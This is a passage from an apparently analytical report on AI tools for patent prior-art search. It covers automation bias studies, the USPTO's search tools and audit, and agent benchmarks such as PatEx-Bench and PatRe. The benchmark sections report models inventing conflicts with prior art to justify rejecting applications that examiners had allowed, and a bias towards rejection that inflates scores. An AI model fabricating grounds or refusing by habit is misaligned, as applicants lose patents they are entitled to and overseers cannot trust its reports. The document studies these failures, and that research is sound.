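The other drawback is that applicants could game the search tool. The US tax authority scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and courts have let it keep the method secret because people who knew it could adjust their returns to score well. Companies already sell patent applicants software that predicts how different groups of examiners will decide, so that applicants can avoid the strict ones. An applicant with an exact copy of the office's search tool could go further and reword a claim until the known prior art dropped out of the results.

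Rai argues for limited secrecy. The office should examine all of a vendor's code and training data, judges should be able to see them in private, and the public should get data on how well the tool performs.

Sigma's developers explained every component and gave examiners controls to adjust because they thought experts would then get more out of the tool and trust it more. The experiment gives some support to this argument for disclosure, since the students most likely to understand such controls were the ones who gained from them.

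Secrecy also raises a question of accountability. A federal court in Texas refused to dismiss a claim by schoolteachers who said they couldn't contest the secret algorithm behind their performance scores, which could get them fired. Rai replies that less is at stake for a patent applicant, who has no property right in an application. That is a fair point about applicants, but it leaves out the competitors whom a mistaken patent would harm. Secrecy also gives limited protection against gaming, because an applicant can test drafts against any commercial tool that works in a similar way, but an outside researcher who wants to find the patent office tool's blind spots needs access to the tool itself.

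Rai calls machine-assisted search "often self-validating" because the parties can argue over whatever it finds, but an empty search leaves them nothing to argue over. Similarly, the legal analysis assumes a refused application because current case law makes it hard to contest a grant on these grounds. The case for doing without full disclosure is therefore strong when the search finds references but much weaker when it finds nothing, since people must then rely mainly on public performance data. Average performance won't be enough, because it hides how the search handles claims that applicants have worded to escape it.

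Lawyers face the same gap. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) studies the rules New York's courts and bar associations have made for using AI. These bodies expect lawyers to understand a tool's limits and check its work, but the error rates lawyers would need for this mostly don't exist. A lawyer can look up a case to see whether the AI made it up, but has to redo the research to find a controlling case the AI left out. Williams wants computer scientists to supply shared error measures, maintained benchmarks and ways for legal institutions to test tools on their own private data.

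### Whether people question the machine

Leaving the decision to an examiner protects the public only if the examiner is willing to doubt the tool. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system failed to flag. An examiner who accepts a mistaken "nothing found" verdict makes the second error, but most of the recent experiments measure the first.

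The experiment closest to prior-art search took place in a simulated court office. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the papers meet a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), 66 law students reviewed real files from Los Angeles, averaging about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes per file. Half of the reviews came from students with an AI assistant, which marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the passages it relied on.

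The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that students working alone had avoided. Only 11 files had defects serious enough to bar a judgment. Students with the assistant rejected 82% of them and students working alone rejected 73%, a difference of one file.

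This is good news for AI that cites its sources, but the task differs importantly from patent search. If the court assistant can't find the evidence, it flags the requirement for a person to check more closely, whereas a failed search in patent examination moves the application closer to a grant. The court's file is also finite, so a suspicious reviewer can read all of it.

Worledge and colleagues built the assistant around quotations because earlier research had found that quotations help people catch mistakes, while explanations of how a system reasoned can make people trust wrong answers more. A search that finds nothing has no decisive passage to quote. At most, it can show the closest document and identify which part of the claim is missing from it.

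People can do much worse when answers are harder to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave report three experiments on general reasoning, with more than 1,300 participants according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Faulty AI answers lowered people's accuracy, yet using the AI made them more confident. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question improved performance overall but didn't remove the effect. Participants accepted 80% of the AI's wrong answers, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

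Other experiments found less deference to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then switch. One group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

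### Experts who see only the results

Expertise usually reduces automation bias. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies with stronger effects used online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to be careful. Judges don't seem to over-rely on computerised risk scores either, according to *Man and machine* (2026), although that research is still young. In a small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower in the more highly trained of two groups.

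Expertise doesn't always keep people from being misled by AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. After seeing it, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and a wrong judgment to a correct one in only 29.

The 7% counts every assessment, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates the danger of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this danger. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from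 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

These radiologists could have overruled the suggestion just by looking at the mammogram, but the most experienced ones still got it wrong more than half the time. An examiner looking at a list of search results can't see the document that is missing, and has to search again to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work.

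*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They did about as badly with planted factual errors, so omissions were no harder for them to catch in that setting. But a doctor who knows the patient's problem has some idea of what a message should contain, while a patent examiner doesn't know whether relevant prior art exists.

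A search tool can find a relevant document but rank it too low for anyone to read it. Researchers who use AI to screen scientific papers read them in the order the tool ranks them. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* found that these researchers have no validated rule for when to stop, and that the ranking itself may influence which papers they include. If the tool ranks the door check 400th and the examiner reads only the first 50 results, the examiner will report that nothing turned up.

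An expert can sometimes tell that a list of search results is wrong from what it lacks. Anyone who knows door hardware would be suspicious of a page full of jar lids. But a better tool would return forty modern door closers, each missing one part of the claim, and to the same expert that would look roughly like the result of a thorough search. Domain knowledge is therefore most useful with a poor tool, because when a good tool misses a single old patent, that knowledge helps only if the examiner independently thinks to look for door checks.

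As a precaution, examiners could write down the terms and places they would try, before seeing any results. Both the tumour-cell and the Military Academy experiments had people commit to an answer first, though neither tested whether that made them more resistant to bad advice. Writing the list would also take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. A direct test would give examiners real search results with the decisive document removed and count how many go looking for it.

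## AI search tools in daily use at the US patent office

Ordinary examiners now have successors to Sigma, though it is unclear whether Sigma itself ever reached them. By July 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had spent about $71.5 million on two AI features for finding prior art, and it has added other AI tools since. The office has published figures on how much people use its AI, but apparently none on whether examiners now miss fewer documents.

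### What each tool does

The More Like This Document tool came first, in October 2021. An examiner who has found one useful document picks it as an "anchor", and the tool lists others that resemble it. Similarity Search followed in September 2022. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the examiner selects text from the application, such as the abstract, and gets a list of similar patent documents. The USPTO adds that the list is ranked, that examiners can give extra weight to chosen parts of the application, and that they can rerun the search when the applicant amends the text. Examiners decide whether to use the results, and the USPTO wants them to keep using other search methods.

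The two features start from different people's words. For the "closure assembly" that is really a door check, Similarity Search starts from the applicant's text, so it may return other documents about pivotable barrier members. More Like This Document can start from an old patent that says "door" and "spring" and bring up others in the same plain language, but only after somebody has found that old patent.

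National Law Review's *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025) reports that by August 2025 some groups of examiners had to use AI search. Presumably they could still disregard the results.

Two months later the office began sending AI search results to applicants through the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, or ASAP!, which was open to new applications filed from October 20, 2025. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* explains that the tool uses the application's technology class and text, including the claims and abstract, to find similar material in databases that include US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. Before an examiner starts work, the applicant gets a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The databases the office names contain only patent documents, so a tool limited to them couldn't find the seed merchant's catalogue,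 however good its model.

Applicants don't have to respond to the list. They can amend their claims, ask the office to postpone the examination, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back. The examiner considers the ten documents like any others in the office's files and doesn't have to cite them unless a rejection relies on them. The list goes into the application's file, which becomes public when the office publishes the application. The list doesn't appear on the front of the patent, so a competitor has to open the file to learn which documents the tool found.

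The office has adopted generative AI, which writes its own text, more slowly. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a webinar with officials that April, says that supervisors had been trying out a generative tool since the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, but that examiners could not yet use one for official examination. The office planned small pilots in which AI would summarise inventions, outline what claims mean and match parts of a claim to passages in cited documents. Examiners would still write every decision, and every AI suggestion would have to be traceable to a source. Requiring a source is a good safeguard against invented references, but it can't help examiners check an AI's verdict that there is nothing to find.

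By September the office had more than 20 AI capabilities, according to *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026). One is Scout, a language model with over 7,000 regular users. Another had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners. Either the April rule had changed or the office doesn't count reading a summary as official examination.

The latest addition is AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, quotes Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, who said in October that with agents a review could take only a year, since examiners "can pick up the phone and have conversations". He seems to mean that examiners would spend the time they save talking to applicants. His forecast is about speed, and how well agents work for prior-art search will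 depend on how much of the searching examiners hand over and how much they redo.

### The case for the tools

Anyone can read a document that an AI tool finds. A bad suggestion therefore wastes a few minutes of the examiner's time, while a good one can stop a mistaken patent. If examiners keep searching as they did before, a second search method will find some documents that the first one missed, even if most of its suggestions are useless. In a webinar that Will covered, Deborah Stephens, the office's chief information officer, described the approach as one in which "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant".

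Delay also does harm, which faster searches would reduce. John Squires, the USPTO's director, says in an office statement that cutting the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to the value of a US company on average. The ASAP! list could save time for both applicants and examiners. An applicant who learns early about an old patent on a door check can narrow the claim before an examiner spends hours on the broad version.

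Examiners seem less enthusiastic. In August 2024 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General surveyed 8,805 of them and got 1,822 replies. Among those who had used the features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. About a fifth of the examiners responded, and the auditors warn that the figures may not represent the rest.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a tool finds the patents that matter. A list of 50 patents is annoying to read when 49 are irrelevant, but it is very useful if the other one defeats the claim.

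A patent practitioner writing on Mondaq makes a more specific criticism of the ASAP! tool: a search based on similar text may overlook the powerful references that experienced examiners gather in personal collections, often through intuition and years of work. Cockburn and colleagues also found such collections in their 2002 interviews. This is a reason to use the tool alongside an experienced examiner, as the office says it wants. It is an objection to the tool only if the applicant or the examiner treats the ten documents as the whole of the prior art.

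The office has had an easier time with AI for trademarks. In March 2026 it launched a tool that assigns trademark applications to classes of goods and services, and within about a month the tool had processed over 67,000 filings. An official quoted by Snell & Wilmer said it had turned "5 months into 5 seconds". IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) attributes the better reception to the task, which has well-defined inputs and outputs that people can verify. This is plausible, because an attorney who sees a brand of garden hose filed under clothing can tell that something is wrong without looking at any other application.

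### What "30% of references" counts

The best-known figure in favour of Similarity Search comes from Jamie Holcombe, then the office's chief information officer, who said that 30% of references result from using it. National Law Review repeats the figure without defining it. The 30% could be a share of the documents that examiners used to reject claims, or of everything they cited, including background. It could cover all applications, or only those where an examiner used the tool. National Law Review notes that it is uncertain how often the tool finds the main references behind rejections.

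The meaning of "result from" is also unclear. Suppose an examiner runs Similarity Search first and finds a patent that a Boolean search would have turned up an hour later. The find is credited to the tool, although the outcome is the same. In groups that require AI search, examiners may run it first more often, so the percentage could rise without examiners finding any more documents.

A clear definition would still leave a bigger problem, because the figure is a fraction of the documents that examiners found. The ones they missed are in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Here is an invented batch of applications for which 1,400 defeating documents exist:

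| | Found by other means | Found with Similarity Search | Total found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners have no AI tool | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| The tool adds new documents | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 |
| The tool finds what examiners would have found anyway | 490 | 210 | 700 | 700 |
| Examiners cut back their other searches too far | 350 | 150 | 500 | 900 |

Holcombe's figure is compatible with each of the last three rows. In all three, 30% of the references come from Similarity Search, but recall, which is 50% without the tool, rises to 71% in one, stays at 50% in another and falls to 36% in the third.

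An experiment could tell these cases apart. The office could switch the tool on for a random half of applications, then have other examiners search again for prior art against the allowed claims in both halves. These examiners would need to use methods other than Similarity Search to avoid repeating its misses. They would miss some documents too, but the two halves could still be compared if the miss rates were similar in each.

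### The inspector general's audit

The patent office is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose inspector general published an audit of the office's AI tools in April 2025. The audit covered two of the six tools the office was using in March 2024. One was the patent search tool, made up of More Like This Document and Similarity Search, and the other classified applications by technology.

The office's 2019 funding request said that the search tool should give examiners additional suggestions of prior art and move the office towards providing searches for applicants, which is roughly what ASAP! later did. But the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the office never turned these goals into specific, measurable objectives. It tracked how many examiners used the tool, but not whether their searches improved. One official told the auditors that the office had broadly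 defined success as implementation alone. After the office had spent $71.5 million, the auditors concluded that "USPTO cannot say whether the tool provides its intended benefit". An official said the office had begun to collect data on this, including on whether searches were more comprehensive.

Among other things, the classification tool marks which technology classes cover something the applicant claims, and examiners can challenge a mark they think is wrong. Somebody drafted a target that "less than X%" of documents should need such a challenge, but nobody ever replaced the X with a number. A target like this was still sensible for classification errors, because an examiner who opens an application can see that it is in the wrong class and has a reason to complain. Search has no similar complaint rate, since examiners don't know which documents they failed to see.

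The technical choices had no clear link to the goals either. The office said it had picked its similarity models because they "address issues of breadth and depth", but it did not define how much of either it needed. Officials said that the director at the time had ordered the search tool and that both tools had to be ready quickly. Examiners had no say before development started.

The auditors also found that the office had no plan for managing risks specific to AI. It relied on the cybersecurity and privacy review that every new computer system must pass. A search tool could pass that review and still miss every door check that an applicant calls a closure assembly. The plan the auditors recommended would identify, document and analyse such risks, and set out how to manage them. For Similarity Search, that could mean regularly testing it on applications with unusual vocabulary and telling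 examiners where it does badly.

Outsiders couldn't run such tests. US law requires the office to make its search systems available to the public, but at the time of the audit it hadn't done so for the AI features. Rai argues for keeping some details secret so that applicants can't tailor their wording to the tool. That might justify part of the lack of access, but the argument depends on the public getting good data on performance, which the office itself didn't have.

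The office accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, while maintaining that its AI practices were "among the most robust in the federal government". It said that the search tool had come with metrics on how examiners used it to make decisions about patentability. As described, though, these metrics still measure use. On risk, the office said that it had started work on an AI framework in May 2024 and was waiting for guidance from the new administration, and that its risk council had rated all of its AI-related risks as low in December 2024. It gave no evidence for the rating, and without data on missed documents, the council could hardly have known how serious the risk of missing them was.

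By the April 2026 webinar, the office had become more specific. Officials promised not to expand generative AI in patent examination without clear evidence of better quality. According to Snell & Wilmer, the measures they named were time saved on routine work, the clarity of the first decision, changes in the number of later filings and rounds of examination, and examiners' satisfaction. These measures are better than counting users, but a mistaken nothing-found verdict could easily score higher on them than a correct rejection. If an examiner misses the old door-check patent and allows the claim, the decision is quick and clear, the applicant has no reason to ask for another round, and the examiner can move on to the next case.

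### Few applicants tried the pilot

The ASAP! pilot gave the office a chance to collect better evidence. The office planned to accept at least 1,600 applications and doubled the target to 3,200 in March 2026, when it also waived the $450 fee. By April 16 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The USPTO (2026) then extended the deadline to June 1 to get more information on the program's effectiveness. It has since closed the pilot, and neither a later count nor an evaluation seems to be public.

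IPWatchdog takes the low numbers as a sign that practitioners doubt the quality of the results. That may be part of the reason, but the rules also kept people away. Applicants had to petition on the day they filed, in a particular file format, and couldn't use the program for applications that continued an earlier one. Some may also have preferred to search privately, since the ASAP! list goes into a file that competitors can read.

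The only detailed reaction is a comment on IPWatchdog's website by an anonymous patent attorney who described taking part. The attorney wrote that three of the ten documents on the list were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". This is one unverified case, and even if the account is accurate, it doesn't establish that the tool failed. Ten poor matches may have been the best that any search could do if the invention was truly new and unusual, but the applicant would get much the same list if the tool had missed a close match.

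Ranked lists can mislead people because the tool nearly always has something to put in the top ten, so it doesn't report that it found nothing. Applicants who read those ten documents and see that none of them threatens the claim may conclude that no such document exists. They draw that conclusion themselves, but it rests entirely on the tool's recall.

The office's plans for evaluating the pilot didn't include measuring recall. The USPTO said it would look at how the lists affected what applicants did and whether it could produce them on a larger scale, and that it might collect data on how useful applicants found them. It could also have checked how often the list contained the document that an examiner later used to reject the claim. This test would be imperfect because examiners could see the list and might rely on it, and because it couldn't reveal documents that both the list and the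 examiner had missed. But it would take little work, since both sets of documents are already in the file.

Comparing participants with everyone else would be less useful, because applicants who volunteer for an early search may be more careful than average or more worried about their claims. A fair comparison would require sending the list to a random half of the volunteers, but 76 applications are too few for that. With 38 in each half, a difference of 20 percentage points in how many got a patent could easily be due to chance.

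GAO reviewed 14 of the patent office's pilot programs in 2025 and found that seven had not evaluated outcomes in a way that could inform decisions about expanding them. For ASAP!, the office said it would follow GAO's recommended practices for pilots where they apply. These practices include setting clear objectives and evaluating outcomes.

### More applications per examiner and less training

Examiners were already short of time when the office introduced the tools. In 2025 nearly 50 randomly selected examiners told GAO in focus groups that they put the number of applications they finish ahead of the quality of the review. An examiner might have 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures, or 27.7 hours for one on satellite communication, to cover the search and all the other work. The credit system also favours the early stages of an examination. A first decision earns 1.25 credits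 and later steps earn at most 0.5, even if the applicant has rewritten the claims and the examiner has to search again. Similarity Search could be especially helpful for these repeat searches, because an examiner can easily rerun it on the amended text.

The office disagreed with the complaints about time, saying that its own data showed no problems and that examiners had enough time, according to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025). It also called the trade-off between time and quality necessary, given its focus on keeping waits short.

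GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, describes the patent office's effort to shrink a backlog that had reached about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025. The office required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, roughly a third of the way to the goal of under 599,000. But the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11%, and examiners were leaving at a rate of 7.6% a year, up from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031 unless more examiners stay.

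Examiners and others interviewed by GAO said that heavier workloads and reduced training could lower the quality of examination. These are opinions, and the examiners' union, one of the groups interviewed, has an interest in lighter workloads. But they fit Frakes and Wasserman's finding that the same examiners searched less and granted more when a promotion gave them less time per application. Reduced training is also a concern when examiners use AI search tools, because finding the most important prior art in the Sigma experiment required expertise in the subject.

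Officials describe the training changes differently. In March 2026, Valencia Martin Wallace, then acting commissioner for patents, told a conference that the office was revising its training so that new examiners would work on live cases sooner. IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026) adds that the office was moving experienced examiners back into core examination work. Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026) reports that the office also planned to hire about 900 examiners that fiscal year and 1,100 the next.

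Whether AI can make up for the lost time depends on how often it finds what the examiner missed. Suppose an examiner working alone finds defeating prior art 70% of the time when it exists, and the tool catches a fifth of what the examiner misses. Together they find it 76% of the time. If a heavier workload then lowers the examiner's own rate to 60%, together they find it only 68% of the time, less than the examiner alone did before the workload grew. If the tool instead catches half of the misses, they find it 80% of the time despite the heavier workload.

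Nobody seems to have measured that share, and it will be hard to work out from the office's results. Workloads, training and AI use all changed in the same period, so if examiners start missing more or fewer documents, the overall error rate won't show how much of the change is due to the tools. The office could have learned more by requiring some randomly chosen groups of examiners to use AI search and comparing them with the rest.

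## AI agents tested on whole patent examinations

The US patent office has tracked how many examiners use its AI search tools, but apparently not how many documents the tools miss. Academic researchers have started to measure this for AI agents that carry out an examination on their own. The most complete attempt is PatEx-Bench, a set of 1,000 test cases that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Novel or Not?* The best agents reached the same decision as the examiner nearly nine times in ten, but none cited even a third of the examiner's references.

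### How PatEx-Bench works

Each case starts from a real US application as the applicant first filed it. The agent must search for prior art, decide whether to allow the claims, and write the first office action with a list of references. It can search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers, but only those published before the filing date.

The agent has three search tools. The first is Boolean search. The second, BM25, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, with extra weight for rare words. The third uses an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This tool could connect "closure assembly" with "door check". All three return only titles, abstracts and basic data such as dates. To read more, the agent must open the document, and it has at most 50 steps for the whole job.

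Wang and colleagues then look at what happened to the references that the examiner had cited, about three per application. They measure recall at three points:

- the share of the examiner's references that appeared in the agent's search results;
- the share that the agent opened;
- the share that the agent cited in its decision.

Suppose an examiner rejected the closure assembly over four old patents. If the agent's searches return two of them, but the agent opens and cites only one, it scores 50% for finding, 25% for opening and 25% for citing. The benchmark averages these scores over all applications. The recall measures cover only claims with known prior art, because the calculation would divide by zero if the examiner cited nothing.

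The test is easier than real examination because the collection contains every reference the examiners cited and is less than a hundredth the size of what they have to search. But the date limit, if applied literally, would exclude earlier applications that were still unpublished when the new one was filed, and examiners can cite those too.

### Correct decisions, missing references

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

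| Model | Same decision as examiner | References in search results | Opened | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.7% | 40.4% | 29.4% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.6% | 41.6% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7% | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

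Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall at all three points. Qwen3.6-27B matched slightly more of the examiners' decisions but cited far fewer of their references, so a high match rate is weak evidence of a good search.

Of every 100 references, roughly 51 never appeared in Claude Opus 5's search results, 13 appeared but the agent did not open them, and 3 were opened but not cited. Most of the misses therefore happen in the search, and most of the others happen when the agent decides what to read from a title and abstract. An abstract describes an invention as a whole, so a patent that matters for one detail can look irrelevant. In one of the article's case studies, the examiner's reference appeared in the search results, but the agent never opened it and then identified only some of the legal grounds for rejection.

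A single query to a specialised search engine did about as well as the best agent. The first 100 results from PatEmbed-Large, an embedding model built for patents, included 46.0% of the examiners' patents, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 5. But Claude had to use a weaker embedding model, which finds only 31.9% on its own, so rewording queries and combining tools did help.

Agents can probably improve on these results. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model in the table, on about 3,000 example searches by GLM-5.3, the share of references in its search results rose from 23.2% to 38.7%. They didn't test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so today's best agents may well do better than the table suggests.

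### How well would an agent do by always rejecting?

Most US applications are rejected at first, so a program that rejected every application without reading it would match many of the examiners' decisions. Its score would equal the share of rejections in the data. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they show the share only in a chart. If the share was 85%, the program would outscore 8 of the 13 models, and at 88% it would outscore them all.

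Shares like these are plausible. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, contains the full examination records of 480 US patents. The records include 435 ordinary rejections, so at most about 91% of the applications started with one, and fewer if some received several. But all of these applications eventually succeeded. Including failed applications would raise the share, since the office has to reject claims before it can refuse a patent.

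The records also contain evidence that models are biased towards rejection. When examiners had allowed an application, the models in PatRe often invented conflicts with the prior art to justify rejecting it. Giving models the real references didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right type of decision 50.0% of the time with no prior art and 46.4% with the references from the examination. These are older models, and they also had to tell first rejections from final ones, but a model with the same bias would do well on PatEx-Bench for the wrong reason.

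The match rate can also hide serious errors in allowances, the verdicts that matter most here. Suppose examiners rejected 870 of the 1,000 applications and allowed 130. An agent allows 100, of which the examiners had allowed 50 and rejected 50. It agrees with them on 820 rejections and 50 allowances, so its match rate is 87%, even though half of its allowances are wrong by the examiners' standard.

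A correct rejection may have nothing to do with prior art. About 28% of the grounds for rejection in the PatRe records concerned unclear claims, inadequate descriptions or subjects that patents can't cover. PatEx-Bench therefore also scores the legal grounds. The score is twice the number of grounds that the agent and the examiner share, divided by the total number that the two gave. If the examiner found a claim obvious and the agent calls it both obvious and not new, the agent gets 67% (2 × 1 / 3). Claude Opus 5 averaged 56.9% on this measure, so its decisions matched the examiners' much more often than its reasons did.

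### Judging novelty from the claim alone

Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, found that a program can score well on their test of patent novelty without access to any prior art. Their dataset, FiNE-Patents, contains 3,658 claims from European applications in computing and communications. Half are original claims that an examiner rejected because a single earlier document described everything in them, and half are amended claims that the patent office granted. A model receives a claim and an earlier document and must classify the claim as new or not new compared with that document.

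Knappich and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the claims alone. It was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the best large language model, which also read the document. BERT had nothing to compare the claims with, so it can't have judged novelty and had probably learned what amended claims look like. The dataset already balanced the lengths of the two groups and left out the numbers that refer to parts of a drawing, but other clues remained, such as the word "wherein" and the punctuation.

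The large models don't seem to have relied on these clues, since the best one got 67.5% right on a set of claims that BERT had misjudged. But how often they called a claim new depended heavily on the set-up. Qwen3.5-397B called 51% of claims new when it judged each claim in one step, and 30% when it first examined every part separately. A smaller Qwen model without extended reasoning called only 3% of claims new and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. With the same error rates on data where examiners had rejected 87% of the claims, it would be right about 86% of the time, close to Claude Opus 5's score on PatEx-Bench.

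FiNE-Patents also tests whether a model can show its evidence. When European examiners reject a claim for lack of novelty, they often split it into parts and cite the passage that describes each one. The best model found 39% of the passages that examiners had cited for each part, and 17% of the passages it returned were among those cited. The second figure probably understates how many of the returned passages were relevant, because an examiner who has cited one passage needn't cite others that describe the same thing.

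A reader can check such passages quickly, which makes them more useful than a verdict alone. But finding them wasn't enough to judge novelty. When Knappich and colleagues gave a smaller model the examiners' own passages, its accuracy stayed at about 62%.

An agent can therefore wrongly report that it found no prior art even after opening the decisive document. Suppose its searches return the document 90% of the time, it opens the document in 80% of those cases, and it recognises the document's relevance in 70% of the cases where it opens it. Its overall chance of catching the prior art, the *r* of the earlier formula, is only about 50%.

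### Missed art or different art

When an agent cites a third of the examiner's references, it may have missed the rest, or it may have found other documents that defeat the same claims. Wada found that European examiners cited only 16% of the references that US examiners relied on, so low overlap alone doesn't prove that a search was poor. But good substitutes should be scarcer in PatEx-Bench than in real life, because the collection includes all of the examiners' references and only a small fraction of other patents. The agent may also have cited documents that don't support its rejection, and reached the right answer by luck or habit.

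Experienced examiners could settle this by reviewing rejections without knowing whether an agent or a colleague wrote them, comparing each cited document with the claim part by part, as in FiNE-Patents. The missing references would matter little if the agents' rejections were justified about as often as the examiners'. If they were justified much less often, agents would be getting credit in the match rate for decisions they couldn't justify.

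An easier check would be to run the agent again on the claims that the office later granted. If it rejected these amended claims about as often as the original ones, its verdicts would depend little on the content of the claims. Researchers could also delete the documents the agent had cited and repeat the search several times. The agent should eventually run out of good references and report that it has. If it kept rejecting the claim over weaker and weaker documents, its rejections would be weak evidence that a claim is unpatentable.

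### Finding one document or finding them all

Even a fair list of references can give a misleading score, because one document can be enough to defeat a claim. Genin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Prior Art Search*, address this with two separate measures. They work at the Russian patent office's research institute. For the first *K* results of each search, they calculate:

S@K = searches that found at least one relevant invention / all searches

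H@K = searches that found every relevant invention / all searches

If an examiner cited more than *K* inventions, H@K requires all *K* results to be different relevant inventions. Both measures count an invention once, however many countries published a patent on it. An agent that finds the German version of a US patent gets credit for the invention, but gets no extra credit for finding both versions.

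The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions of the same tool. Patsnap, which sells patent search software, reports that its novelty-search agent found at least one X document, the European label for a reference that defeats a claim on its own, in 85% of 340 test cases. The agent found only 37% of all the X documents. Both figures are the vendor's own, and they are consistent with each other. If half of all claims have defeating prior art and *r* is 85%, an empty search is wrong 13% of the time. Someone who mistook the 37% for *r* would put the risk at 39%.

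The 85% probably overstates *r* too. Such a test includes only X documents that an examiner found, so it leaves out the ones that are hardest to find.

Genin and colleagues' measures have the same weakness, since they score a search by how close it comes to the examiner's. They also treat all cited documents as equally relevant, so finding a background document counts as a success. The results will also depend on how many documents an office cites. The US patents in the study's data have about 23 citations each, and the Russian ones about 2. If a search had an independent 10% chance of finding each cited document, it would find at least one for 91% of the US patents but only 19% of the Russian ones.

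Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatentAgentBench*, reduce the dependence on any one examiner by combining X documents from several offices. All of them work for Patsnap, and the agents in their test used a commercial patent search service. On 80 novelty searches, recall varied enormously with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Hermes | OpenClaw |
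|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 19.4% | 21.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9.4% | 11.8% | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.3% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 21.9% |

No harness was best for every model, and GLM-5.3 found more than three times as much with Codex as with Hermes, though some of the lowest scores may come from runs that failed for technical reasons. A patent office that changed an agent's harness would have to measure its recall again, even if the model stayed the same.

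### How contestants scored 99.89

The US patent office's contest shows how badly a benchmark can fail. The office wanted to turn AI results into queries that examiners could understand. It gave contestants a patent and its 50 nearest neighbours, as chosen by an AI model, and asked them to write a Boolean query that returned those 50. The top six teams scored between 95.90 and 99.89 out of 100, and Chikkamath and colleagues investigated how they did it.

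Teams got around the limit of 50 words and operators per query by replacing spaces with hyphens. The counting program split queries at spaces, so a query that should have counted as 17 words and operators counted as 1. The office had also published the answers, so teams could look up the target patents and search for combinations of words that occurred in only one of them. One of the winning team's fragments combined "lumos", "lysc" and a classification code, and returned a single patent.

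Joining about 25 such fragments with OR found half of the targets without any wrong results. The scoring rewarded this precision, although recall matters more in a prior-art search. According to the second-place team, 25 correct results alone scored 84, while 25 correct results mixed with 25 wrong ones scored 50.

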